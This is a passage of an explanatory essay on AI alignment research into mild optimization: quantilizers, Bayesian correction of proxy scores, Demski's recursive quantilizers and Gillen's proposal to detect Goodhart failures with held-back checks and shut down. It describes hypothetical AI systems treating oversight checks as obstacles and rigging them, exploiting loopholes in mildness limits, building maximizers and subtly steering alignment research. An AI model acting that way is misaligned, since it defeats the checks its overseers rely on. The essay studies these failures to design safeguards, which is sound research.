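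The system's beliefs about values stay fixed after deployment. That prevents the failure in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that scans a human brain and becomes certain of the wrong target. It also means that people who later object can't change those beliefs without retraining the system.

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, sees value in a principled limit because he dislikes methods that give people a slider between safety and capability. Everyone must then be persuaded to keep it near the safe end. He would prefer a theory that identifies which setting gets people the most of what they want. He would like even more a method where capability and alignment always improve together, though he thinks both may be unattainable. Gillen says his method is exactly the kind of theory Demski asked for. In the simple formula, lowering q below √(2k) worsens the guarantee, so a developer gains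 nothing by going further. But a developer who was persuaded to accept a lower estimate of k would again be tempted to lower q.

### Correct the scores, then limit the search

An agent with the right beliefs about its own errors wouldn't need to limit its optimization. *AISC team report*, a June 2023 follow-up by Gillen and a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, illustrates this with proxies whose noise varies from action to action. As in the ten-action example, the highest scores come mostly from the noisiest estimates, so expected true value peaks at a moderate proxy score and falls back towards the average beyond it. An agent that knows this can maximize expected true value by choosing an action with a moderate score, while a quantilizer that ranks actions by their raw proxy scores will sample from the highest scores, where expected true value is lower.

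In practice the agent has only an estimate of the right beliefs. If it maximizes expected value according to that estimate, it is again maximizing a proxy. The team doubted that adding beliefs about its beliefs would help, since the first set should already include everything the agent knows. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski similarly asks why a mixture of approximate value functions should be safe to optimize if each one is unsafe alone. He also withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully solves the regressional case.

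The team turned to soft optimization to handle the remaining errors, but had not finished testing it when the report came out. The two methods work well together because Bayesian correction lowers k by adjusting the scores, and the limit on optimization then protects against mistakes in the correction.

### Learning the limit along with the target

Designers can get a quantilizer's proxy, base distribution or value of q wrong. In *Learning Normativity*, from November 2020, Demski proposes that an AI learn all three. He compares this to learning a language, where teachers make mistakes and grammar books are incomplete, but children still learn correct usage and some end up better at it than their teachers. Demski thinks people's feedback about values is also imperfect, as is any rule for interpreting the feedback and any rule for judging that rule. He suggests using a quantilizer at every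 level, so that no level relies on a perfect score.

His revised design, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, selects among question-answering systems. People can ask one of these systems to solve a problem, but they can also ask it for a way to score other systems, or for a base distribution of systems that are probably safe. The process works as follows:

1. People supply a first base distribution and a first scoring rule, and a quantilizer uses them to select some systems.
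2. One of these systems supplies a new base distribution, another supplies a new scoring rule, and a quantilizer uses them to select the next systems.
3. The process repeats until another round makes no difference.

No system scores itself. In the first round, people's feedback is taken literally, so they can always rule out behaviour they dislike. In later rounds, their feedback can be used to infer what they meant.

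Demski himself lists several problems with the design, including that its bound on harm weakens with each round. If a fraction c of the base distribution is catastrophic, n rounds can raise the risk to as much as c/qⁿ. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

Later rounds might be safer because the systems get better at recognizing catastrophes. A comment under the post suggests accepting a new system only if its chance of catastrophe is, for example, at most half the previous system's. If the first round had a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk across all rounds would be at most 2 in 100,000. But the systems estimate these risks themselves, and one bad estimate could ruin every later round.

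The process can also drift, because a poor scoring rule tends to select systems that propose more poor scoring rules. Demski expects that many value systems could sustain themselves this way, most of them unlike ours. The initial distribution therefore has to be good enough that each round improves on the last, which makes it hard to specify. The same comment suggests starting from small variations on a system that already works, but even a small change might alter how the next system scores its successors. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this project.

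### Using a limited system to find the exact target

The two strategies can also be used one after the other. Gillen wants a softly optimizing AI mainly to help alignment researchers find a more permanent solution, which people would then use to build more powerful systems. In this plan, soft optimization only has to work until a better target is available.

A reviewer of *Recursive Quantilizers II* defended this general approach, doubting that anyone would find a method that works for arbitrarily capable AI and preferring methods whose failures people can notice and fix. For example, an AI could return to a safe default whenever it met a situation that wasn't on an approved list, and people could extend the list over time. The reviewer thought a method that worked for AI well beyond human level would be enough, because people could use the resulting AI to design the next one.

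Demski replied that an AI only slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could already do serious damage, for example by steering alignment research in a particular direction. This is a strong objection to the staged plan, because alignment research is the work the AI would be doing. He also argued that safety can't rest on a series of claims that something is "probably fine", and wanted each such claim replaced with an estimated probability.

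Another difficulty is that a quantilizer protects only against failures that are rare in its base distribution, and wrong theories are not rare. Suppose that 5% of researchers' proposals are convincing but wrong, that 0.1% are convincing and right, and that reviewers can't tell them apart. An AI that samples from the reviewers' top 1% of proposals will choose a right one only about 2% of the time. Sampling from a smaller top fraction won't help, because convincing proposals score the same whether they are right or wrong.

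So the plan works only as well as people can check the results. To check that a theory is about the right concept, they would need the kind of evidence Wentworth looks for, such as different lines of research arriving at the same definition.

The plan also takes time, and other developers may not wait. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* describes this problem for low-impact AI. While some people use limited systems to reach a stable future, the first person to set a system's aggressiveness too high ruins the effort for everyone. Under the staged plan, somebody can likewise build a strong optimizer before anyone finds the exact target.

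### Mildness as a fallback

Yudkowsky's advice in LessWrong's *Mild optimization* is stricter. Designers should make every part of a system as sound as they can and fix every flaw they know about. They should then add mildness in case they missed something, but not plan to depend on it. The staged plan does depend on mildness, since it uses the AI before anyone has a sound target.

A fallback helps most when it fails for different reasons than the main system. If the target has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw and the limit on optimization has a 10% chance of failing, independent failures would occur together only 1% of the time. But the failures may well not be independent, because a reward model and a base distribution learned from the same human data could share mistakes.

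In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, from January 2025, Gillen proposes another fallback, modelled on how machine-learning researchers detect overfitting. These researchers hold back some data during training, then check whether the model does well on it. Gillen suggests describing a goal in more ways than necessary and holding back some of the descriptions. For example, an AI might plan how to get hot coffee onto a user's desk in five minutes. Its designers could then check that the plan makes no loud noises, keeps the building's energy use normal and doesn't change the number of people in the house. If the plan fails these checks, that suggests the goal was badly specified, and the AI should shut down.

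The checks are informative only if nothing has optimized the plan to pass them. Suppose there are eight independent checks and a bad plan has an even chance of passing each one. Only about one bad plan in 256 will pass them all. But if the designers keep adjusting the goal and trying again, they may produce enough bad plans that one passes, and stop there.

A planner that knows about the checks may treat them as obstacles. Gillen proposes giving the AI a conditional goal of pursuing the task if it is correctly specified and shutting down otherwise. The AI should treat the correctness of the specification as something it can find out but not influence, like a fact about the past. He admits this could be very difficult to build into an advanced AI. As a precaution, he would make shutting down worth more than completing the task, so that an AI able to rig the test would rig it in favour of shutting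 down.

One critic pointed out that such checks can also block clever, unexpected solutions. One of Gillen's checks, for example, requires the AI to use the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out ordering from a café. Gillen replied that the checks should include only things people actually want, though he agreed that he may have been unclear about this in places. Good checks are therefore partial descriptions of V, and the fallback works better the more designers know about the target.

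### Loopholes in the limit

Every combination needs a definition of mildness, and Yudkowsky warns that strong optimization may find loopholes in that definition too. A limit based on KL divergence still allows a policy to produce extreme outputs, as long as it does so rarely.

An adequate definition of mild optimization should count the optimization done by anything the AI builds. It should also count daemons, Yudkowsky's term for optimizing processes that arise inside the AI or in its environment, even if only as a side effect. It should still allow the AI to build another mild AI.

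A definition of limited optimization has to identify optimizers of any kind and measure how hard they optimize. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth lists optimizers among the concepts that need true names, so limiting optimization may depend on the same kind of theory as finding an exact target. Yudkowsky expects progress on this problem to come mostly from theory, because current machine-learning systems and toy problems don't represent it well.

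The loophole argument applies fully to a penalty on effort, because the agent is trying to reduce that penalty. It is weaker against a quantilizer that samples from a fixed list, which isn't trying to reduce any measure of mildness. The quantilizer's cap on probabilities is exact, and no amount of searching can get around it, so in that narrow sense the cap is already a true name. The cap may still not be enough for safety, because one permitted action might start a maximizer.

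This advantage may not last as systems become more capable. Gillen thinks developers could program a soft optimizer by hand at low or medium levels of optimization, but might have to train one at the levels where it would be most useful. Training would then reward whatever scored as mild on the developers' measure, and the system could again exploit any loophole in that measure. In 2023, Gillen's best guess for how to stop a quantilizer from building a maximizer was to penalize plans that gained much more power than expected. That penalty would need a measure of power that also survives optimization.

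A true name for optimization might still be easier to find than one for human values, since it wouldn't have to include everything people care about. But Demski thinks that while researchers remain so confused about what a preference is, it is hard to be confident that a mild optimizer won't badly violate people's preferences.
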